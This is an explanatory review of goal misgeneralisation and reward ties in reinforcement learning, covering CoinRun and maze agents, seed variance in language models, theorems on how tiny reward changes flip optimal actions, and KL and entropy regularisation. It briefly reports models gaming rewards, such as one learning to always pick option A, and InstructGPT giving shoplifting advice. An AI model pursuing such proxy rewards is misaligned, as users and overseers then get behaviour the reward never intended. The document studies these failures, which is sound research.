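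The same kind of tie appears in CoinRun, where agents trained on 100,000 generated levels learned to run to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes by chance, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agent hit visible coins slightly more often than invisible ones, so it may have had a weak tendency to collect them.

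Later replications suggest that any such tendency was small. Shah and colleagues trained agents from ten seeds and found nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, reports that the standard agent beat the comparison baseline by 3.63% and suggests that this margin may simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In training, the coin also stood next to a wall, so heading for the wall earned the same reward as heading for the coin or the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned to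 value the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

Varying the coin's position in training removes the tie, and in this game a little variation had a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the position in more than 2% of levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied it in every level, but only within the rightmost 20%, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

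Small amounts of variation in training aren't always enough to change what an agent learns. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

Training can also fail to correct a behaviour that only rarely lowers reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had met situations without monsters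 and did not have this problem. The short runs contained some evidence that apples earn reward and shields don't, so this was a near-tie between policies rather than an exact tie.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they can't show how common it is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. One exception is an agent from earlier research that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following. It did much worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

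### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks the tie more directly, in experiments that compare ways of training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In some mazes the cheese is in the corner, so reaching the cheese also means reaching the corner. Agents trained by every method scored well on these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, some agents scored poorly on finding it. The researchers then rescored the same agents with a reward for reaching the corner, which they had never used in training. The results suggest that the agents that missed the cheese could still navigate and were heading for the corner.

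*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes. Its authors train agents to seek one object, or two objects in succession, then record how often the agents choose each of two objects placed in front of them. They model the agents' preferences with a few hidden quantities that change over training, an idea borrowed from psychological theories of how animals learn associations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but it doesn't give the probability of this happening.

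Evidence from language models was at first less clear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training rarely included harmful requests, so "be informative" and "be informative unless it causes harm" earned similar rewards. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward may have favoured the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers. All three explanations fit the behaviour, but only the first involves a tie.

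*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a cleaner case, in which researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Answering correctly and choosing the first option therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned to choose by position. This change also appeared on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Like the CoinRun levels, the training questions were designed to contain the tie.

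Yang and Park (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with seeds, reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses (the error that training minimises) all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and each test question mixed the two groups.

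The median model answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. The models' best scores on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss predicted these scores poorly, as only two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question was a somewhat better predictor (a correlation of 0.51), but many models that did well on those questions failed on the mixed ones.

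Yang and Park trained two weak models to imitate a strong model's outputs. On the original text, the weak models' most likely next token then matched the strong model's 83 to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but their accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 7%. When they instead made the weak models match the strong model's internal activity, accuracy rose to 27 and 28%. Two models can therefore produce very similar text and still differ in what they can learn next.

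Yang and Park also tested Pythia, a family of public language models with ten training runs per size that differ only in seed. They fine-tuned the models on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. These models are small by current standards, and Yang and Park say they do not know whether the effect persists at larger scales.

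Seeds can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case, and it included randomness from sampling the model's answers. The result is evidence about ties only to the extent that the runs fitted their training data equally well.

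### When tied models agree

The main objection is that accuracy in training conditions usually predicts accuracy elsewhere quite well. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 image models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy under a distribution shift, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%. The points often fell almost on a straight line. Its R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.996 for a recreated version of the ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but those with similar held-out accuracy tended to lose about the same amount.

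Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified case with two classes of data, each spread evenly around its average. Suppose that the shift scales the distance between the classes by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. With many input dimensions, nearly every linear classifier then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

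where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, two classifiers that were both 95% accurate will both be about 87.5% accurate after the shift, even if they use different features. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a given classifier relies on.

The result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues studied shifts that depend on the classifier, using simple networks with equal held-out error. For any one network, they could find a small shift that roughly tripled its error but barely affected another network trained from different random weights. Similarly, moving the coin in CoinRun changes exactly the feature that separates the two tied policies, whereas making every level slightly darker might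 have affected both equally.

The pattern can also fail under real shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on Camelyon17 tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. The fit between accuracy on small photographs and accuracy on the same photographs with random noise added was also poor, with an R² of 0.44. Using noise with the same statistical pattern as the photographs raised the R² to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

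Models with the same held-out accuracy can still differ under a shift, even when the R² is very high. Suppose accuracy under the shift has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across a varied collection of models, and models typically fall 2 points from the line that predicts it from held-out accuracy. The R² is then 1 − (2/20)² = 0.99, but ten models with the same held-out accuracy would typically span about six points under the shift. A strong overall trend is therefore good evidence that a much better model will stay better, but weaker evidence for choosing between tied models.

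Some language model results also support the objection. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with modified text had lower loss on held-out text than the baseline, and their average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was also higher than its 41.0%. Loss was a less reliable guide to how the models ranked, since the most accurate one had only the third-lowest loss. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how versions of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model with different seeds learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. Their performance developed in much the same way even though the components most responsible were in different layers, which shows that different internal solutions do not always lead to different behaviour.

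All these comparisons use average accuracy, which can be equal for models that give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are each right 60% of the time but give the same prediction on only 20% of examples. That is the least agreement possible at this accuracy, since both models must be right on at least 20% of examples. If the examples on which they disagree include a group of users or a kind of request that later becomes more common, the two models' accuracies will differ.

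## Why can a tiny change in reward flip the chosen action?

A tiny change in reward can flip the chosen action because the agent picks the highest-valued action, however small its lead. If two actions are tied, an extra thousandth of a point for either one settles the choice. Developers often make changes this small, for instance when they retrain a reward model or reword a rubric. In July 2025, Xu worked out when such a change leaves the best policy unchanged and when it produces a very different one.

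### Action values change smoothly

The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the rewards that the best possible behaviour would earn afterwards. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the next step's reward by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

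Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)).

Suppose a developer changes every reward by at most ε, and let D be the largest resulting change in any action's value. The first term on the right changes by at most ε and the second by at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, changing the rewards by 0.001 can change a value by up to 0.1, because small changes add up over many steps. Xu takes this bound from earlier work and builds on it to reach a less reassuring result about actions.

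### The best action can still switch

If two actions tie for best with a value of 5, an optimal policy may choose either. If the value of one rises to 5.001, the other is no longer optimal. Xu shows that a small change in reward can abruptly shrink the set of best actions in this way, but cannot suddenly add an action that was clearly worse.

The optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if each situation has only one best action, both under the original reward and under all rewards close to it. Because a language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, this continuity means that a small enough change in reward leaves its choices unchanged.

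With a tie, the proof has to show that a small change in *reward* is enough to switch the action, since the example above changed the values directly. It works backwards. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ are tied in some situation. Raise the value of a₂ there by a small amount δ and leave the other values as they were. Then rearrange the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces exactly these new values:

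R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)).

The first term changes by at most δ and the second by at most γδ, so the new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that makes a₂ the only best action. The same argument works for a₁, so a tiny change can overturn the policy's choice whichever action it had chosen. Designers can use this deliberately, for example by adding a small length penalty to select the shorter of two correct answers.

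Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. Xu measures its size by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. A policy that was uniform over m tied actions gives each one a probability of 1/m. After the change, one action has a probability of 1, so the distance is

1 − 1/m = (m − 1)/m.

If a policy chose uniformly among tied actions and now always takes one of them, the distance between the old and new policies is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten, however small the change in reward. If the policy always took a₁ and now always takes a₂, the distance is 1.

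The theorem guarantees only that some small change flips the choice. Some changes don't, such as adding the same amount to the scores of both tied actions. But if each score contains its own random error, an exact tie will almost always break, and either action is equally likely to score higher.

### How large a lead is safe

The bound on values also shows when a flip is impossible. A reward change of size ε can lower the best action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ) and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays best if its lead is greater than

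2ε / (1 − γ).

The table gives this safe lead for a reward change of 0.001.

| Discount factor γ | Largest change in a value | Safe lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step task) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 2 |

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly proves that when situations are divided into regions by their best action, small changes can alter the choice only near the borders between regions, where the leading action is barely ahead.

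A lead smaller than the one the formula gives is not guaranteed to survive. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1.00 at every step forever and another leads to 0.99. With γ = 0.99, their values are 100 and 99. Lowering the first action's rewards by 0.005 and raising the second's by 0.005 produces an exact tie, and the formula gives 2 × 0.005 / 0.01 = 1, which is the original lead.

In many tasks, however, the condition is too cautious, because it assumes that the reward changes count against the best action at every step. A language model often receives one score at the end of its response, without discounting. The value of an unfinished response is then the highest final score it can still reach. If final scores change by at most ε, this value also changes by at most ε, so an action that leads by more than 2ε stays the best choice however long the response is. The factor 1/(1 − γ) matters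 more for agents that collect rewards over many steps.

Real reward models can easily fail even the weaker condition. Ten reward models scored the two responses about a running routine. If the margins are roughly normal, two of these models chosen at random would rank the responses in opposite orders about half the time.

A large gap in reward makes the top-ranked action harder to displace, even when that action is bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the smallest reward change that would flip an action from better than the policy's average to worse, or the reverse. The baseline agents, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, needed a larger change than agents trained with the paper's own method. Yet the baseline agents' average number of safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 as noise in the human feedback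 rose from 0 to 30%.

### What a flip costs

A flip near a tie loses very little of the training reward. A policy that is optimal for the changed reward falls short of the original optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar bound for estimated values, in which choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most twice the estimation error.

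*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that noise harms an agent's choices most when the gap in value between two actions is about as large as the noise. Suppose the error in the measured gap is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The expected loss is the true gap times the chance of choosing the wrong action.

| True lead | Chance of the wrong action | Expected loss in reward |
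|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 22.7% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

When two actions have nearly equal rewards, an agent that can barely tell them apart will choose the worse one almost half the time but lose almost no reward.

That reassurance covers only what the reward includes. In the earlier example of two patches that pass the same tests, suppose a developer adds a formatting check worth 0.001, and only the narrow patch satisfies it. The optimal policy now always writes the narrow patch. If it previously wrote the general one, its training reward rises by 0.001 while its accuracy on later inputs falls from 100% to 60%. None of the bounds above limits this drop in accuracy. Xu contrasts language models with programs that play Go, where only winning matters and equally good moves are interchangeable. A language model's text is itself the product, so users may care which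 of two equally rewarded responses they get.

### Making the choice gradual

Developers can soften the jump with entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. At each step it adds α times the policy's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is highest when all the actions are equally likely. The number α is called the temperature, and the best policy becomes

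π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α),

with the sum taken over all actions b. Here the values Q also include the entropy bonuses that the policy can expect later. With two actions, the better one has probability σ(lead/α), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Xu proves that if rewards change by at most ε, this policy changes in total variation distance by at most

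ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof again starts by bounding the change in the values, which is still at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound holds because entropy regularisation replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with the smooth function α log Σ exp(Q/α), which changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. The formula for π then implies that a value change of size d changes the probabilities by at most d/(2α).

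The policy is therefore continuous at any positive temperature, but at low temperatures a small change in reward can still shift the action probabilities sharply. For example, if one of two actions in a one-step task leads by 0.01, lowering its reward by 0.01 and raising the other's by 0.01 reverses the lead.

| Temperature α | Probability of the action before | After | Change | Xu's limit on the change |
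|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 5 |

A limit of 5 has no effect, since the distance can't exceed 1. At a temperature of α = 0.001, the policy behaves almost exactly like one that always takes the better action, so near-ties stay sensitive unless the temperature is large compared with the likely changes in reward. Tasks with many steps need much higher temperatures for the same guarantee. To keep the shift to at most 0.05 after a reward change of 0.01, the one-step task needs α = 0.1, and a task with γ = 0.99 needs α = 10.

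High temperatures also make a policy worse at its task. Suppose one response scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.5. At a temperature of α = 0.1, each of the others is about 148 times less likely than the best response, but together they outweigh it, and the policy chooses the best response only 13% of the time. Xu acknowledges this drawback and notes that such a policy may produce subtly flawed text that scores only slightly lower. A penalty for diverging from the reference policy also makes choices change more gradually with reward, but it draws the policy towards the reference policy's probabilities rather than equal ones.

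Entropy regularisation also treats false and true ties the same way. It would make the two tied patches equally likely, so accuracy on later inputs would be predictable but not good, at 80%.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of bound to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, and examines what happens to tied actions as the temperature falls towards zero. The policy need not end up choosing evenly among the best actions. Suppose two first moves are tied, and one leads to a single good continuation while the other leads to three equally good ones. The second move gets an extra entropy bonus of about α log 3. The action probabilities depend on this bonus divided by α, so the temperature cancels. With a discount factor near 1, the policy therefore picks the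 second move about three times as often as the first at every low temperature.

Jhaveri and colleagues remove this preference by using two temperatures. They compute values at one temperature and choose actions at a higher one, and they lower the first faster than the second. The extra bonus then shrinks toward zero relative to the temperature used to choose actions, so the policy approaches an even split between the two moves. With this method, we know in advance which optimal policy training should approach, but a later change in reward can still break the tie.

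### Experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model

Xu also looked for this sensitivity in a large multimodal model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. Training used prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each group. Models 1 and 2 used the same data in the same proportions and differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model. Model 3 used the same reward models as Model 1, but its training data excluded about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

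Xu compared the models on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. On many of them, performance changed substantially between Models 1 and 2 and between Models 1 and 3. Xu takes this as strong evidence that a small change in reward can greatly change the policy.

Xu provides only limited evidence that a tiny change in reward can flip the chosen action. The paper doesn't give the size of the change to the safety reward model, so we can't compare it with the change in behaviour. A modification that looks slight overall could have changed some scores a great deal. Xu also reports no repeated runs with the same rewards and different seeds. Two training frameworks gave comparable learning curves and final performance, which is somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show how much two otherwise identical runs would differ on these benchmarks.

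The experiments didn't measure ties. If the theory explains the shifts, they should occur mostly on prompts where the best responses had nearly equal scores. Benchmark averages can't show this, so testing it would require recording the gaps between the top scores before the reward changed and checking which responses switched.

The comparison with Model 3 is also a step removed from the theorems. Xu treats a model trained with several reward models as if it followed a single effective reward,

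R_eff(s, a) = Σ w_k(s) × R_k(s, a),

where R_k is the k-th reward model's score and the weights w_k(s) add up to 1 in each situation. If no reward model changes by more than ε, the effective reward doesn't either, so the earlier results carry over. But the proofs keep the weights fixed. Removing prompts on which safety and helpfulness conflict leaves every reward model as it was and may well change the weights.

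Repeated runs in other research show why a single comparison is hard to interpret. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, with three seeds for each, and measured what it calls behavioural dependence.

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The averages differ by about 0.06, but the runs with the accuracy objective span 0.18. Someone who ran each objective once could have found a large difference in either direction.

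Larger models have shown much less variation in some tasks. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents with 35 billion parameters for machine learning work, using three seeds per method. Success rates had standard deviations of 1 percentage point or less on both familiar and out-of-distribution tasks. If Xu's benchmarks were equally stable, a shift of several points would be unlikely to come from the seed. However, results for the small Llama model in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggest that safety scores may be less stable than success rates.

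*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives a more convincing example of a reward change that alters behaviour. It trained coding models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, varying which tests were kept for training, with three seeds per setting. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy was almost the same with the strictest filter (61.7%) as with the full set of tests (61.6%), but the models trained with the strict filter consistently failed more often by exceeding resource limits. This difference held across seeds at both sizes, so it is much more likely to come from the tests than from chance. Dropping many tests isn't a tiny change in reward, though, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about arbitrarily small changes.

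The same caution applies to some of the earlier findings that Xu reinterprets. In one, Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of responses that satisfied every constraint in the user's request fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A reward for correctness alone gives the same score to a correct answer that respects a length limit and one that ignores it, so a false tie could explain the decline. But this was an entire round of training with a new reward, so the result is better evidence about incomplete rewards than about tiny changes in reward.

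### Trained policies are not optimal policies

The theorems compare optimal policies, but training may stop well before the policy is optimal. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for two actions and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If p is the probability of the better action, log(p/(1 − p)) grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times that action's lead in reward. Raising p from 50% to 90% therefore takes a thousand times as long with a lead of 0.001 as with a lead of 1. In a run of ordinary length, the near-tied actions would stay close to their starting probabilities, and reversing the lead would barely change the result.

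Some training methods remove this protection. Xu's settings include group normalisation with eight responses per prompt. In its usual form, group normalisation subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If four responses score 0.500 and four score 0.501, they rescale to the same values as scores of 0 and 1 would. Training then favours the slightly higher-scoring responses just as strongly, and a change of 0.001 can reverse which responses it favours. If the other responses' scores vary widely, the standard deviation is larger and the 0.001 gap stays small after rescaling.

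Actions can also flip during training when the reward hasn't changed. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied two agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and usually taking the one with the highest estimate. On average, a single update changed the top action in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of situations, and the median answer was 1,000. In the game Pong, about 5% of choices still changed at each update after performance had levelled off.

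Near-ties seem to account for part of this, since a training method that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced the changes. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) had already found that wider gaps improve agents that act on approximate values, without changing which policy is optimal. But Schaul and colleagues found that most switches were between actions with different effects, and that adding redundant actions to the games made little difference. Among their tests on a partly trained agent, only replacing deep learning with a linear method had a large effect. They think the most likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where each update changes the network's estimates in many situations at once.

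Most language models learn by adjusting probabilities rather than by always taking the action with the highest estimated value, so these rates don't apply to them directly. The rates do show that a changed action is poor evidence of a changed reward. Xu makes the related point that noise in training may keep pushing a policy from one tied strategy to another, and leaves the combined effect to future work.

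### A changed reward is not a changed environment

Sensitivity to the reward also differs from sensitivity to a new environment. Xu's theorems compare the best policies before and after a change in reward, in the same environment. Under distribution shift, the policy usually stays the same while the situations it faces change. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun changed neither the trained agent nor the reward for reaching the coin.

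Xu suggests that the theory also explains why a minor change to the prompt can suddenly change a model's style or safety. The theorems don't establish this, because a policy can respond very differently to two similar prompts even when the reward function stays the same.

The two kinds of sensitivity are connected because the value of an action depends on both its rewards and its consequences. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference in optimal action values between two tasks. For a single action, the bound starts from

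|R − R′| + γ × Σ V′(s′) × |T(s′) − T′(s′)|,

where R and R′ are the action's rewards in the two tasks, T(s′) and T′(s′) are its chances of leading to situation s′, and V′(s′) is the best value available there in the second task. The full bound adds the differences that can arise at later steps. A change in what an action leads to therefore affects its value in the same way as a change in its reward.

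Suppose two actions earn the same immediate reward, and success leads to a situation worth 10 while failure leads to one worth 0. The first action succeeds 90% of the time and the second 89%. With γ = 0.9, the first action's value is higher by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. If its success rate falls to 88% in a new environment, its value drops by 0.18 and the second action becomes better by 0.09. Cutting the first action's immediate reward by 0.18 would have had the same effect. Either kind of change can reverse a small lead, but a policy that has finished training will keep taking the first action after the environment changes.

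*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) finds the same pattern for changes in an agent's surroundings that Xu found for changes in reward. It studies very large groups of agents, in which the best action for one agent depends on how the others are distributed across situations. When that distribution changes, the limit on how much action values can change doesn't depend on the temperature, but the limit on how much the policy can change is inversely proportional to the temperature.

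In a false tie, the two kinds of change can also happen one after the other. In the patch example, the formatting check selected the narrow patch during training, and the harm appeared only when the software received new kinds of input.

Near-ties between policies can be useful. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, look for policies whose reward stays nearly the same when their parameters change slightly, so each is nearly tied with its neighbours. In simulations, these policies performed better when actions were disturbed or when the environment or rewards were altered. An agent that shifts between near-tied policies loses little measured reward, although the policies may still differ in ways the reward doesn't capture.

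## What decides between equally rewarded behaviours during training?

When two behaviours earn the same reward, training usually favours the one the model was already more likely to produce. Small differences in score, random events during training and rules that developers add can all override this tendency. Most of these factors are unrelated to how well the two behaviours will work later.

### The reference policy

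Reinforcement learning for a language model starts from an existing model, the reference policy. Many developers penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. If π is the new policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises

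average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when π = π*.

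Dividing the formula for response A by the one for response B gives their odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the two responses keep their original odds, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore can't help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*).

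Suppose the reference policy writes the narrow patch from the earlier example three times as often as the general one. The table shows the best policy's odds of writing the narrow patch rather than the general one, first with equal rewards and then with a slightly higher reward for the general patch.

| Lead of the general patch | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
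| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 7,342 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 49 | 1 to 1.7 × 10²¹ |

When the two patches earn equal reward, the policy writes the narrow patch three times in four, so it is right on 70% of later inputs. If the general patch earns 0.05 more reward, then at β = 0.01 its odds are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, and accuracy rises to 99%. The same lead for the narrow patch would lower accuracy to 60%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, and at that strength almost any gap in reward outweighs the reference policy.

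The reference policy is a sensible tie-breaker if the behaviours it favours suit the conditions the model will meet later. However, its probabilities come from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so a model trained mostly on quick fixes will keep writing them when other fixes get the same reward.

### Why one tied answer can crowd out another

In practice, tied responses often don't keep their original odds. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both, across different values of β and random seeds. All but one of the standard runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model had preferred. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this unless the starting model almost never wrote 2.

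The way training approaches the best policy may be part of the explanation. Take a simplified policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and no KL penalty. A gradient step raises a response's logit in proportion to

its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong one has 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so the first step raises the correct responses' logits in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the more common response gains more from the same reward. By the time the wrong response has fallen to 10%, the odds between the correct ones have gone from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and when it reaches 1% they are about 24 to 1. If the more common response is the narrow patch, accuracy on later inputs drops to 62%. In a real network, responses share weights, so the odds may change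 differently.

Dymetman gives another reason, which applies even to the best policy a network can reach. In a toy example, three of five responses are correct, and the ideal policy would give them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%, as the reference policy does once the wrong answers are removed. Suppose the network can't represent that policy exactly and can only reach one of two others. The first is correct 93% of the time with nearly the ideal mix of answers, and the second is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second earns 0.05 more reward but incurs about 0.78β more penalty, so it scores higher overall whenever the penalty weight β is below about 0.064. Developers who weaken the penalty to get more correct answers may therefore lose most of the variety among those answers.

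*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely counteracting it. A weak penalty may not counteract it much. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of unreliable checkers, that any positive KL weight β prevents a complete collapse onto wrong answers, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to one as β shrinks.

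GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of rarer good answers. If z is the most likely good response, every good response y receives z's reward plus

β × log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

In the patch example with β = 0.01, the general patch gets an extra 0.011, which makes the two patches equally likely. In many runs with this method, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. But like entropy regularisation, the method treats true and false ties alike.

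### Groups that give no update

In GRPO, the advantage of a response determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, GRPO sets every advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only a KL penalty, if there is one, then contributes to the gradient from that group. Without a penalty, the odds between the tied responses change only as a side effect of updates from other prompts.

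Tied groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be tied on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known success rates. In *PAPO* (2026), the proportion of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training as a 7-billion-parameter model improved, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time. The paper notes that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess receive identical advantages.

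One popular method, DAPO, discards tied groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This saves updates but not computation, since the model has already written the discarded responses. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-ZVP, which uses the tied groups instead. It raises the probability of every response in an all-correct group and lowers it in an all-wrong group. In correct responses, the training signal is strongest on tokens where the model was most uncertain. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with the same number of updates for each method.

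| Method | 1.7B model | Responses generated | 8B model | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 1× | 49.9% | 1× |
| Discarding tied groups | 32.9% | 2.5× | 49.6% | 5.3× |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 1× | 55.1% | 1× |

RL-ZVP improved accuracy without extra sampling, so tied groups can contain useful information. But it doesn't compare the tied responses with one another. If all eight patches in a group pass the tests, it reinforces both narrow and general ones, so the kind the model writes more often gets more reinforcement.

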